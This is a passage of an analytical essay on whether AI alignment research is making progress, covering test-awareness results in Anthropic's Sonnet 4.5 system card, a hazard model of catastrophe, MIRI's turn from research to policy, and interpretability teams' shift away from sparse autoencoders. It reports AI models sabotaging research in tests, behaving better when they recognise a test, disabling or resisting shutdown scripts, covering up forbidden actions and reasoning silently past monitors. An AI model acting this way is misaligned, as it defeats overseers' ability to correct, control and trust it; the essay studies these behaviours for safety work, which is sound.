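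Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in September 2025, contains the clearest example. The model took misaligned actions in none of 100 invented scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But in more than 80% of cases, its output also included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's researchers then partly suppressed patterns of internal activity that they associated with this awareness and ran the scenarios again. The rate of misaligned actions was between 0 and 5% in most versions of the experiment and rose to 8–9% in the worst case. Random disturbances of equal strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbance alone does not explain the rise.

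The fall from 11% to 0% overstates the progress on its own, but the worst case alone shows almost no progress, since chance could easily produce the difference between 9 and 11 failures in 100 scenarios. The worst-case comparison is also slightly biased against the newer model, because the researchers did not alter the older model's awareness.

Other tests in the same document support a more favourable reading. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, and suppressing its awareness of being tested raised the rate to only a few percent. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, suppression changed nothing. The researchers also repeated the experiment on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from partway through its training. Suppression made that version behave much worse, in some cases worse than Claude Sonnet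 4, so later training had improved the model's behaviour in some ways that did not depend on recognising tests. The researchers concluded that the progress was partly real.

The result doesn't show that the model was behaving well to deceive its examiners. Anthropic points out that noticing a test might simply remind a model of its principles, and that the suppression may have slightly disrupted the model's reasoning. Either way, the measured rate would be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real.

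Outside observers disagreed about how much to trust the improvement. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which had tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, replied in effect that the model had also improved on tests where it lacked the context to know it was being tested.

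The doubt also applies to the automated audits that Leike took as a sign of progress, since Anthropic's September 2025 model was among those that did well in them. When the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested during 50 such audits, concerning behaviour became more common, but never more common than in two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. This result is consistent with Leike's conclusion that the newer models were better, although the audits probably exaggerated the improvement.

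Researchers can also lose a measurement entirely when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage Willison quotes from the report on that model. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research discusses evidence that models develop this awareness even when nobody has accidentally trained it into them, though he thinks questions about cause and effect remain. Some testers now measure the awareness directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company and how well the models could tell a test from real use.

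### The effect on risk

Most alignment researchers care about whether their work makes a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has measured this effect, and benchmarks and behavioural tests are stand-ins for it. Gan builds an economic model that treats the effect as unknown to see how much depends on it.

The model describes a leading AI company during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs if it has not happened yet:

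hazard = (h + k·v)·e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating the current model for a month, k is the danger of each step up in capability, and v is how fast capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger, because e^(−0.69) is about one half. The productivity of safety research is how much a month of work adds to S.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of research at the company's usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure comes from guesses by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed and at about 40% under strict safety rules. Gan treats those rules as a twelve-month pause at the start. A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 over the period, and 40% to 0.51. A year of research has to remove nearly two-thirds of the hazard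 to make that difference, or 8.3% a month compounded. If the group had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would have given about 3.6% a month.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the hazard under a monthly ceiling and to delay no advance in capability by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from merely operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, that takes at least 17.2 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, and the two promises allow 30 months for the whole period. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. At 69% or more, both can be kept if the company spends a year entirely on safety research and then resumes development, still putting all its spare computing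 power into safety. At 69%, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Between 57% and 69%, it is not known whether any policy can keep both promises.

In monthly terms, those thresholds are reductions in hazard of about 4.8% and 5.8%. No existing benchmark or behavioural test comes close to distinguishing them.

Whether slowing down helps can depend on how much safety research achieves. One proposal reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which delays development by a year in Gan's scenario. If safety research achieves nothing, the proposal raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating each dangerous model.

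The calculation also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects just as well against later ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as capability rises, the one policy that worked succeeds only if research is more productive than Gan's main scenario assumes. Better tests of present models would not remove this uncertainty about future systems.

Gan states that the numbers follow from judgments and are not estimates. The 75% is high compared with the medians of 5 to 10% in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. So a researcher can't use the model to determine whether safety work is futile. The model does show that any claim that the work is or isn't reducing the risk is about a quantity that nobody has observed. That quantity also covers all of a company's safety research, and a single agenda could contribute far more or far less than its share.

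### Proposed standards of evidence

Researchers who can't measure risk directly can still make their claims easier to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from the fact that most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, which is much harder. If a model passes 100 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result holds only if the tests resemble real use.

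Navaie proposes eight principles, under which researchers would publish their hypotheses before running a study, report failures and null results, match the strength of each claim to the evidence, and keep a running list of what they don't know. The requirements would be stricter when the stakes are higher. Researchers doing exploratory work would only need to label conjectures clearly, disclose conflicts of interest and list the main uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure would also need an independent team to replicate the result or try to break it.

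Independent checks seem to be rare. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence about the field, and the confidence interval for the share with independent checks runs from 0 to 28%. Navaie plans a larger study with two coders.

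Navaie's principles would help both sides of an argument about whether research is futile. When teams publish only their successes, an agenda looks better than it is. When they quietly drop an approach, outsiders can't tell whether it failed or the team ran out of money. The principles are meant to make claims auditable, and Navaie does not claim that auditing can certify a system as safe. They also apply mainly to claims of success. Nobody has proposed similar rules for claims that an agenda has failed, though people make career decisions based on such claims.

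A strict standard of proof can encourage pessimism. If success requires showing that catastrophic failure cannot occur, then halving the failure rate does not count as success, even if researchers do it repeatedly. That standard may be right for deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but a researcher who uses it to judge each year's work will conclude that nearly every year was wasted.

### What progress would have looked like

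Whether it was true in late 2025 that alignment had made no progress depends on what progress means. If it means that models misbehave less often in tests, the claim was false, because the rate of research sabotage had fallen from over 40% to a few percent at most, even when the models' awareness of being tested was partly suppressed. If it means a proof that a model will behave well in every situation, the claim was true. If it means a lower chance of catastrophe, nobody could tell. A tired researcher who makes the claim may not notice which meaning they have in mind.

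How much a lack of visible progress should count against a research agenda depends on how good the measure of progress is. Suppose a researcher thinks an agenda is 40% likely to be futile. A good measure shows improvement for 90% of sound agendas and 10% of futile ones, so seeing no improvement should raise the estimate to 86%, and seeing improvement should lower it to 7%. A noisy measure that is easy to satisfy by accident might show improvement for 60% of sound agendas and 50% of futile ones. Seeing no improvement would then raise the estimate only to 45%, and seeing improvement would lower it only to 36%, so neither result would justify despair or celebration.

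These percentages are invented, and few researchers could supply real ones for their own agenda. But anyone who offers "I see no progress" as evidence is implicitly relying on such estimates. They should therefore be able to describe a result that a sound agenda would probably have produced by now and a futile one probably would not. Proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal that researchers can't measure, can make that description concrete.

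It matters whether the researcher gives this description before or after seeing the results. After seeing them, a demoralized researcher can dismiss the fall in sabotage as superficial and ask for a proof, while an enthusiast whose proof has just failed can point to the same fall as progress.

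## MIRI's decision that alignment research would not succeed in time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on alignment for about twenty years before concluding that such research would very probably not succeed in time. It published its reasons at each stage but kept most of the research secret, so outsiders know much more about its reasoning than about its results.

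According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical research into what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals.

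### The research push of 2017

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new projects that involved more engineering. It wanted foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections developers use to train neural networks. It hoped to find parts of thinking that people could understand as thinking, which is not easy with a trained network. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

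A year later, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

It matters which of these was the cause. If MIRI carried out the work badly, another team might succeed with the same idea. A flaw in the theory would count against this agenda but not others, while the difficulty of the subject would lower every team's chances. Soares and many colleagues still had some hope in the theory. Some staff stayed to try to rescue the work, while others left or explored new ideas. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says MIRI was looking for approaches with better odds.

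Another reason Soares gave was that MIRI thought it was moving too slowly to finish before AGI arrived. A team in that position can be right to drop an agenda that it still thinks may be sound.

The 2020 statement contains a little evidence about the researchers' state of mind. Many of them had spent the pandemic living and working together in the countryside, and MIRI reports that the benefits were surprisingly large, including faster feedback and more willingness to change direction. MIRI names the retreat from the 2017 projects as the largest such change. Donors had given about $6.4 million that year, so money was not the problem either. An organisation's cheerful account of its own year is weak evidence of its researchers' mood, but this one fits poorly with the idea that they gave up because they were exhausted.

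### "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered anonymous questions from invited participants, and MIRI later published the transcript as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. When asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, he said it was technical, because even a careful group that reached AGI first would not have time to align a system powerful enough to stop the next group, which might be only three months or two years behind.

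Another participant asked whether public fear could slow the research down. Yudkowsky doubted that a delay would help if nobody could use it to solve the problem, and he expected governments to respond by racing to build AGI themselves. Prompted by a colleague, he acknowledged in a preface that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't attempt it.

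On 1 April 2022 he posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. The date left readers unsure how literally to take it. The post declares that humanity will not solve alignment and proposes that people aim to die with more dignity, which Yudkowsky measures by the log odds of survival. With p as the probability of survival, that is

dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns about as much dignity as raising it from 10% to 18%, although the second change increases the chance of survival by about eighty times as much. The measure gives people who expect to fail a reason to keep working. So even this post, probably the field's best-known expression of despair, did not claim that individual effort was pointless.

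"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022) sets out the reasons in 43 numbered points. Several concern the step from weak systems to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky argues that researchers have to align the first dangerously capable system on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody to try again, and he expects methods that work on weaker systems to fail at that step. He also writes that the field is not making useful progress on the problems that would kill people.

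Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating that claim with a different one, that people can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand. The distinction matters a good deal to a researcher's view of the field's prospects, because each generation of models gives alignment researchers more practice if they can learn from earlier failures. If they can't, good results on today's models are no reason for hope.

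### Policy before research

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. The MIRI update says alignment research is very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It asks governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the legal and technical means to halt it later.

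The update attributes this to two changes of mind. MIRI had become even less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about persuading the public, because ordinary people and politicians had responded more sensibly than it had predicted. In March 2023, *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky demanding a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but more likely to work than anything else.

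Some of MIRI's staff disagreed with the new priorities, and the update includes an objection from research manager Lisa Thiergart. She agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength over the longer term and wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. She also wanted research on safety standards, including how to base AI regulation on measurements.

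Thiergart disagreed with MIRI about what it should do, but she did not say that alignment would be solved in time. MIRI partly took her advice. Stewart reports that Thiergart and Peter Barnett were starting a team for technical work on AI governance and hoped to expand it to between five and eight people by the end of 2024. But MIRI and its agent foundations researchers parted ways that year, and the researchers continued their work independently.

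In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for an international halt. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee not speaking for MIRI judged both the book and the older agent foundations work clear successes. The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. It is reasonable to call a bet right even though it failed, but that judgment is also a comfortable one for someone who works there.

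### What the reasons support

MIRI's statements give four main reasons, which support different claims.

| MIRI's reason | Claim it supports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Its own projects achieved little | This agenda failed | That MIRI stopped, but hardly anything about why |
| Other researchers avoid the core difficulties | Other agendas will fail too | The published arguments and papers, but not which difficulties will prove central |
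| AI capabilities are advancing too fast | The field will not succeed in time | The pace of capabilities, but not how much alignment work remains |
| The public and politicians are listening | Policy is a better use of effort than before | The public reaction, but not whether it will lead to a halt |

The first reason draws most on MIRI's direct experience and is also the hardest for outsiders to check. In the 2021 discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote that nearly all he knew about one unpublished MIRI agenda was that it involved programmers who used the language Haskell. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that for some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it failed. MIRI may have had good grounds for secrecy, since it feared that publishing would help others build dangerous AI sooner. As a result, though, other researchers have received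 MIRI's conclusion without most of the evidence, and they add no evidence by repeating it.

The fourth reason raises the value of the alternative, which can justify a change of work even if alignment research looks as sound as before, so it is not evidence that the research is futile. MIRI says its hopes for research and for policy both changed, but the decision alone doesn't show how much each change contributed to it.

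The decision also doesn't require near-certainty. One commenter on the 2024 update put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50%, and thought this more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development. The commenter had argued with MIRI since 2011, when they thought MIRI was overconfident that it could solve both AI and alignment quickly. They now suspected MIRI was overconfident about how hard alignment is.

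### Whether the pessimism was self-protective

If MIRI's own approach failed, its leaders would find it easier to believe that nobody else's could work. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi raised this suspicion in a comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, which he himself called a rant. He wrote that some of the field's first thinkers had pursued problems that fascinated them and treated everybody else as fakers. When they saw that they were not making progress, he said, they mostly declared that "everyone was still full of it" rather than switching to something else. He also wondered how much depression might be affecting their view, and wished that MIRI would try to solve alignment with neural networks.

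Another reader, Lukas Gloor, stated the suspicion most sharply in order to reject it. He shared Shimi's impression that agent foundations had not been very important, but he did not think this was enough to show that Yudkowsky's pessimism was "a face-saving strategy his brain tricked him into adopting". He wrote that researchers often work on things that turn out not to matter much, and that he trusts them more when they admit it and change course. He added that optimists have motives too, because their skills and connections in the AI industry would be worth less if alignment turned out to be very hard.

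Shimi answered that he had not quite meant face-saving. He objected mainly to people who call everything doomed without giving useful criticism of particular projects, and he traced part of that attitude to MIRI's long-held belief that only its own approach was real. He gave MIRI some credit for changing its mind but faulted it for taking so long.

John Wentworth argued that Yudkowsky's reasons long predated the failure. He thought they were in the Sequences, the essays on reasoning Yudkowsky had written more than a decade earlier, which many of the people now demanding an explanation had not read. The commenter Vaniver compared the field to people building a bridge to the moon. Stronger metal lets them build higher, which looks like progress, but the moon moves relative to the earth, so no single structure could join the two. Someone who understood this would be the most pessimistic person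 on the building site and also the best informed.

Another commenter preferred the example of a man who has concluded from studying his genes that exercise can't build his muscles. He could still go to the gym for a month and see. Similarly, MIRI's staff could spend an hour a month working on the problems of ordinary neural networks and publish whatever they found. This experiment would help correct a mistaken theory, but it wouldn't help the bridge-builders, who could work for a month or ten years and find every metre encouraging.

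Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended people's right to say that their field is in a bad state, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had described MIRI's own work as inadequate too. Ben Pace asked Shimi to describe how the current work could lead to success. Shimi named several projects, including one that tests whether neural networks learn the same concepts as people. He later said the exchange had made him think about success as well as whether researchers were making progress.

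Shimi also apologised for having been aggressive and uncharitable. He had misread Yudkowsky as accusing researchers of pretending to care, when Yudkowsky had complained that their work, however interesting, did not bring a solution much closer. Years later another reader called the apology "an unhealthy obeisance" and argued that anger is a reasonable response to the way Yudkowsky belittles other people's work. Shimi had mentioned at the time that he was close to burning out. That may explain his tone, but it doesn't refute his complaint about the lack of useful criticism, just as low spirits would not refute Yudkowsky's arguments in "AGI Ruin".

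The Sequences and two later statements suggest that MIRI was pessimistic about other people's alignment research before its own 2017 projects failed, so the failure is unlikely to have caused that pessimism. The 2020 statement says that MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals, which implies that they already were before the projects failed. A commenter in 2026 quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky said "I did my crying in 2015", two years before the projects began. Both statements are MIRI's own accounts of its past, and the second comes from memory.

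They don't rule out self-protection altogether. A group that has argued for years that everyone else is on the wrong track has a reputation to defend long before its own work fails. MIRI's frankness about its failure doesn't settle the question either. An honest group would admit failure, but so might a group that found this easier to admit because it thought everyone else was failing too.

### Few attempts and similar ones

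One commenter on the 2024 update accepted that the situation looked bad but denied that this showed much about the future. By the commenter's count, perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can look hopeless merely because it has the wrong concepts. Physicists in the late nineteenth century, for example, searched for the ether for decades because they all took absolute rest for granted. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but did not take the last step.

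Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that work of this kind can solve alignment and that, if it can, each independent attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. Fifteen independent failures would lower the estimated chance that alignment can be solved this way from 50% to 17%. If the fifteen people shared so many assumptions that their work amounted to three independent attempts, the estimate would fall only to 42%. If each attempt instead had a 2% chance of succeeding, even fifteen independent failures would lower the estimate only to 42%.

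The commenter also argued that conceptual progress often looks sudden to everyone except the person making it, and gave Einstein, Newton and Darwin as examples. All three succeeded, so the examples suffer from survivorship bias. Darwin took about twenty years to get from his main idea to *On the Origin of Species*, which supports the claim that outsiders can't see progress coming but offers little reassurance to researchers with a deadline.

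Much of the disagreement may be about timing. The commenter thought a solution was possible within ten years. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, though one person's was 52. Both the commenter and MIRI could therefore be right if a solution comes within ten years but shortly after AGI.

The commenter also worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would keep people from trying, and that there would then never be enough different attempts to settle the matter. Another reader said that MIRI's announcement had already demoralized many young people who might have worked on the problem. Someone replied that they had also found it demoralizing, but that MIRI should work on what it thinks can succeed rather than keep up an effort it doesn't believe in to encourage others. That seems right about MIRI's choice of work, but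 MIRI still has a duty to tell newcomers how much of its pessimism rests on evidence they can examine.

### Evidence from later years

The claim about speed has held up best. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* finds that capabilities were still improving exponentially in early 2026, and that progress may have accelerated recently as AI began to help develop AI. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also from 2026, rejects much of MIRI's view of the difficulty. It argues that some older worries do not apply to language models, that the problem is probably easier than the Apollo programme was, and that it may be 10–20% solved. Like MIRI, however, it concludes that the field does not look on track to finish in time. A researcher can therefore disagree with MIRI about how hard alignment is and still accept its forecast.

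Both sides cite the behaviour of current models. Duncan Sabien, who defends MIRI's position, writes that MIRI's predictions about misaligned behaviour at the present level of AI, including deception, hacking and unplanned drives, are coming true. Models have done these things, but newer models have done them much less often in tests. If the bad behaviour confirms MIRI's theory, its decline has to count against the theory to some degree.

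Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that researchers will not see anything like the full problem until it is almost too late. If so, the misbehaviour and the improvement are both weak evidence, and MIRI can't cite the misbehaviour as support. One critique of the 2025 book calls a theory functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. Such a theory could still be true, but researchers would have to judge it by its arguments, because experiments on today's models could do little to confirm or refute it.

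Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) partly supports MIRI's claim that the field avoids the core difficulties. Ngo writes that the field once treated alignment as a hard scientific problem but has largely given up on deep conceptual progress in favour of improving existing systems step by step. He thinks agent foundations is the only part that still consistently aims at such progress. If he is right, MIRI described the field accurately, but the 2024 objection also becomes stronger, because the absence of a breakthrough doesn't show that one is impossible when few people are looking for it.

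His readers disagreed about whether the theoretical work has produced much. One thought little had come out of agent foundations, and an early contributor called it an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems people are now building. Another reader suspected that intelligence is too complicated for theories as simple as those of physics. The reply was that motion must have looked just as complicated before Newton, and that people can hardly tell a messy subject from one they don't yet understand.

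Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, objected that Ngo had been too kind to MIRI, which had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Other readers disputed how long MIRI had held that plan, and Ngo thought the plan was a relatively safe mistake because it began with theory. If Dai is right, MIRI was once far too hopeful about what it could do. By its own account, it was later too pessimistic about the public, which reacted better to warnings about AI in 2023 than MIRI had expected. Governments have not agreed to the halt MIRI wants, so nobody knows whether its hope in policy is better founded. MIRI's errors in both directions give little reason to suspect a constant bias toward despair, but they are a reason to attach a wide margin of error to its forecasts about alignment.

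## Interpretability teams that gave up full understanding as their main goal

MIRI published its conclusion but kept most of the research behind it secret. Two teams that study the inside of neural networks, one at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, have also given up what had long been their main goal, full understanding of those networks. They published much of the work that preceded the decision, so outsiders can check what the evidence supported.

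Both teams work on mechanistic interpretability and once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), quotes an early statement of the purpose, which was to help people explain the safety problems of current models, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of powerful future models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could succeed at interpretability before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

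### Splitting activity into readable parts

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Each neuron produces one of these numbers, called its activation. Researchers can study a network by finding out what makes each neuron respond, but some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the patterns before they can interpret them.

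A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to do the untangling. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W and b values to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + β·Σfᵢ

The first term is the copying error. The second penalises using many features at once, and β sets their balance. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one concept. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts that this family of methods can locate.

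In April 2024 the Google DeepMind team had two main goals, to make SAEs work on larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. It judged SAEs mostly by their error in copying a model's activations at a given sparsity (how few features they used at once). In one version of this measure, researchers replace part of a model's activations with the SAE's copy and check how much worse the model gets at predicting text. If a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations deleted, and 2.3 with the copy, the SAE has recovered 97% of the loss.

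Even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses only 3% of what it is meant to reconstruct, that 3% could contain whatever makes the model deceive people. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues looked back at their SAE work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had found designs with lower error, but could not say how low the error had to be or how much a given reduction showed about whether SAEs were useful. Lower error was likely whether or not SAEs would ever be useful, so as evidence of usefulness it had a likelihood ratio close to 1. They felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, they had learned little either way about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

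### A prediction that failed

The team learned more by testing a prediction about what SAEs should be able to do. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the outcome in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals.

They compared SAEs with a much simpler method, the linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt by the total. It learns its weights from labelled examples. A probe that uses every activation can pick up accidental patterns, for instance that harmful prompts in the training set happen to be longer. The team expected a probe that used only a few readable SAE features to pick up fewer of these patterns and so work better on new jailbreaks.

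The probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse than the ordinary probes, which performed almost perfectly and need less compute. The team decided to put less effort into basic SAE research, at least for now.

The ordinary probes were already almost perfect on this task, so no method could have beaten them by much. SAEs could still have matched them, but they did worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also compared the methods in difficult conditions, where the simple ones were more likely to do badly. SAE probes did not consistently beat them there either. SAEs at first looked promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these findings as substantially more negative than those the researchers had posted a few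 months earlier.

Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent. But the researchers who reported the failure had spent much of 2024 on the method and had more reason to hope it would work than fail. Others can also rerun the comparison, so the researchers' mood at the time is largely irrelevant.

SAEs did have some successes. For example, they helped researchers discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them, but it still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

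### The rule for a good proxy task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had made a larger change over the previous year, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help AGI go well. Nanda explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which began with case studies that had influenced him.

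The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that matters for safety but that it usually can't measure on today's models. It then picks a proxy task that it can measure. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test.

The task can be about understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model behaves in some way can predict what will happen when they change part of it. In another task, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and a second group, who don't know the goal, try to find it. The team admits that even this task has a flaw. The second group's dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could do much of the task with a good search engine.

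The team also recommends trying the easiest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They made clear that the shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. They had no need to look inside the network. (Others later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

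The team suggests that researchers doing exploratory work without a task set a time limit in advance, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task on which their insight makes a difference. They may extend the limit once. The team grants that some work, such as developing new network designs, needs longer.

A proxy task can stop measuring progress toward the goal it stands for. The team's example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it ought to lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss every lie that a model planned without writing one. Researchers who keep improving their score on that test may feel they are making steady progress.

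A task can also stop tracking the goal because the models change, even if no one optimises too hard for it. In 2025, reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning was enough to explain its behaviour. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported newer models whose thinking was harder to follow from what they wrote. A team that had used written reasoning to check whether it understood a model would have to re-examine its task, even if its scores had stayed the same. The DeepMind team recommends regularly asking how a task could stop tracking the goal, but this only works if someone thinks of the way it actually happens.

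### Anthropic's change of direction

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking them into readable components. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change was gradual, and by May the team's page on Anthropic's website already contrasted its early work on mapping mechanisms with its growing use of interpretability on real models.

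Most of the reasons were problems that had become urgent. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so people needed to find out what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Anthropic had also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their thinking silently, people who monitor their output will miss more, and tools for reading internal activity will become more valuable.

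One such tool turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Much like an SAE's training, this rewards only accurate rebuilding and does not directly require the descriptions to be true. The researchers therefore also tested the tool on a task. AI agents that used it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model outperformed baselines without it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

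Lindsey does give one pessimistic reason, that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. In 2025, the DeepMind team also thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, and larger SAEs kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had left unexplained. The team suspected that networks contain some readable structure, which drives most of their important behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers had made little progress in understanding. But it said this picture was not decisive and that it could not rule out achieving more ambitious goals with more time and investment. It considered the promise of the new approach its strongest argument for the change.

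In the stopping rule p = c/(λV), difficulty lowers p, the belief that the old goal is attainable, or λ, the rate at which work towards it succeeds. Urgency raises c, the value of the alternative. Suppose λ = 0.2 and V = 50 as before, and a researcher thinks there is a 15% chance that full understanding is attainable. With c = 1 the cut-off is 10%, so she should continue. If incidents like those at Anthropic make the alternative three times as valuable, the cut-off rises to 30% and she should switch, even though she has learned nothing new about full understanding. A student who hears that two leading teams have stopped and infers that networks are incomprehensible has mistaken a rise in the value of the alternative for evidence that full understanding is unattainable.

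Employers can also affect which work looks valuable. The DeepMind team expected readers to suspect that it had to prove its usefulness to Google. It denied this, saying that it had a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. Those people have no stake in Google's opinion of the team, but the team also thanks them in the announcement for shaping its thinking, so their agreement is not independent support for its view.

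### "Everyone sure seems to have given up"

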